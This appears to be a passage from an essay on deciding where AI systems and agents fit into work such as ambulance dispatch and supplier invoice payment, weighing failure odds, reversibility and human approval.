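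People also get around restrictions. Doctors have used ChatGPT for clinical decisions without asking their hospitals, and a clerk whose employer bans AI can paste an invoice into a private account. A ban can leave the company with the same errors and no record of them. A restriction may also fail without anyone breaking it, because some makers of industrial equipment now build AI into their devices. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to have suppliers disclose such features and to keep the ability to turn them off. Limits on what AI can access are harder to get around than limits on its use. A clerk can secretly show a chatbot an invoice but would find it hard to give it the company's bank login, particularly if the bank also requires a physical key.

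The most serious objection is that refusing a better system can cost lives. Suppose that a general system for dispatching ambulances would save 30 more lives a year than the present method, but could fail in a way that would cost 1,000 lives before anyone corrected it. If p is the chance of such a failure in a given year, the system saves lives on average as long as

p × 1,000 < 30

which means that p has to be below 3%. Leaving the system out is then no more cautious than using it, since 30 people a year would die of the caution.

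The probability p is hard to estimate. By the same calculation as for the invoice agent's test payments, engineers would need about 98 years without a failure to be 95% confident that p is below 3%. Testing in 98 cities for one year would be enough only if the cities' failures were independent, which is doubtful because all 98 would be running the same model. When a failure could cause a nuclear war, no realistic saving would justify this much uncertainty. For ambulances, having the system advise a human dispatcher would be a sensible compromise and might keep much of the benefit.

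That compromise works only if the dispatcher can do the job without the system. Parnas thought programs that almost always work were dangerous because people come to depend on them, and CISA warns that operators may lose the skills they need when AI fails. People kept in charge of a task therefore need paid time to practise it.

### Deciding about the invoices

The company that pays suppliers can now break the job into parts. For each part, it can ask whether it can specify the work, whether it can bear the worst result, whether it can undo that result, and whether a simpler program would be enough.

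| Part of the job | Can the company specify it? | Worst likely result | Can the company undo it? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices that match an order | Yes | A forged or repeated payment of up to $10,000 | Sometimes | Fixed program |
| Reading scanned invoices | Mostly | A wrong figure in the queue | Yes, before payment | General system, with figures checked against the order |
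| Writing to suppliers | No | A leaked price list or a costly promise | Seldom | Agent drafts, clerk sends |
| Changing bank details | Yes | Every later payment goes to a thief | Seldom | Clerk, after a phone call |
| Settling exceptions | Partly | A large payment to the wrong account | Seldom | Agent recommends, clerk decides |

The agent does much of the work here but never holds the bank login. Because it reads suppliers' emails, giving it the login could let a stranger who writes to the company access its account directly. A language model could also write the fixed program for the first row. The company should start by asking its larger suppliers for electronic invoices.

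A manager might reply that the clerk is now the bottleneck. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a week and the fixed program pays 800 of them. If the clerk needs 10 minutes for each of the other 200, they take about 33 hours. If the agent's drafts reduce that to 3 minutes each, they take 10 hours. Most of the saving comes from letting the agent prepare the work. Letting it pay the invoices as well would save the remaining 10 hours, or $400 a week at $40 an hour.

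One wrong $10,000 payment that the clerk would have caught would cancel out 25 weeks of that further saving. The company handles 5,000 exceptions in that time, so the change is worthwhile only if the agent makes fewer than one such mistake per 5,000 exceptions. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because a clerk who approves 200 drafts a week will miss some mistakes too.

While the clerk is still approving payments, the company can collect the evidence by recording every draft that would have sent money to the wrong place. It would need about 15,000 exceptions without such a draft to be 95% confident that the rate of these errors is below one in 5,000. That would take 75 weeks, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then, so much of the evidence would be about a system the company no longer used.
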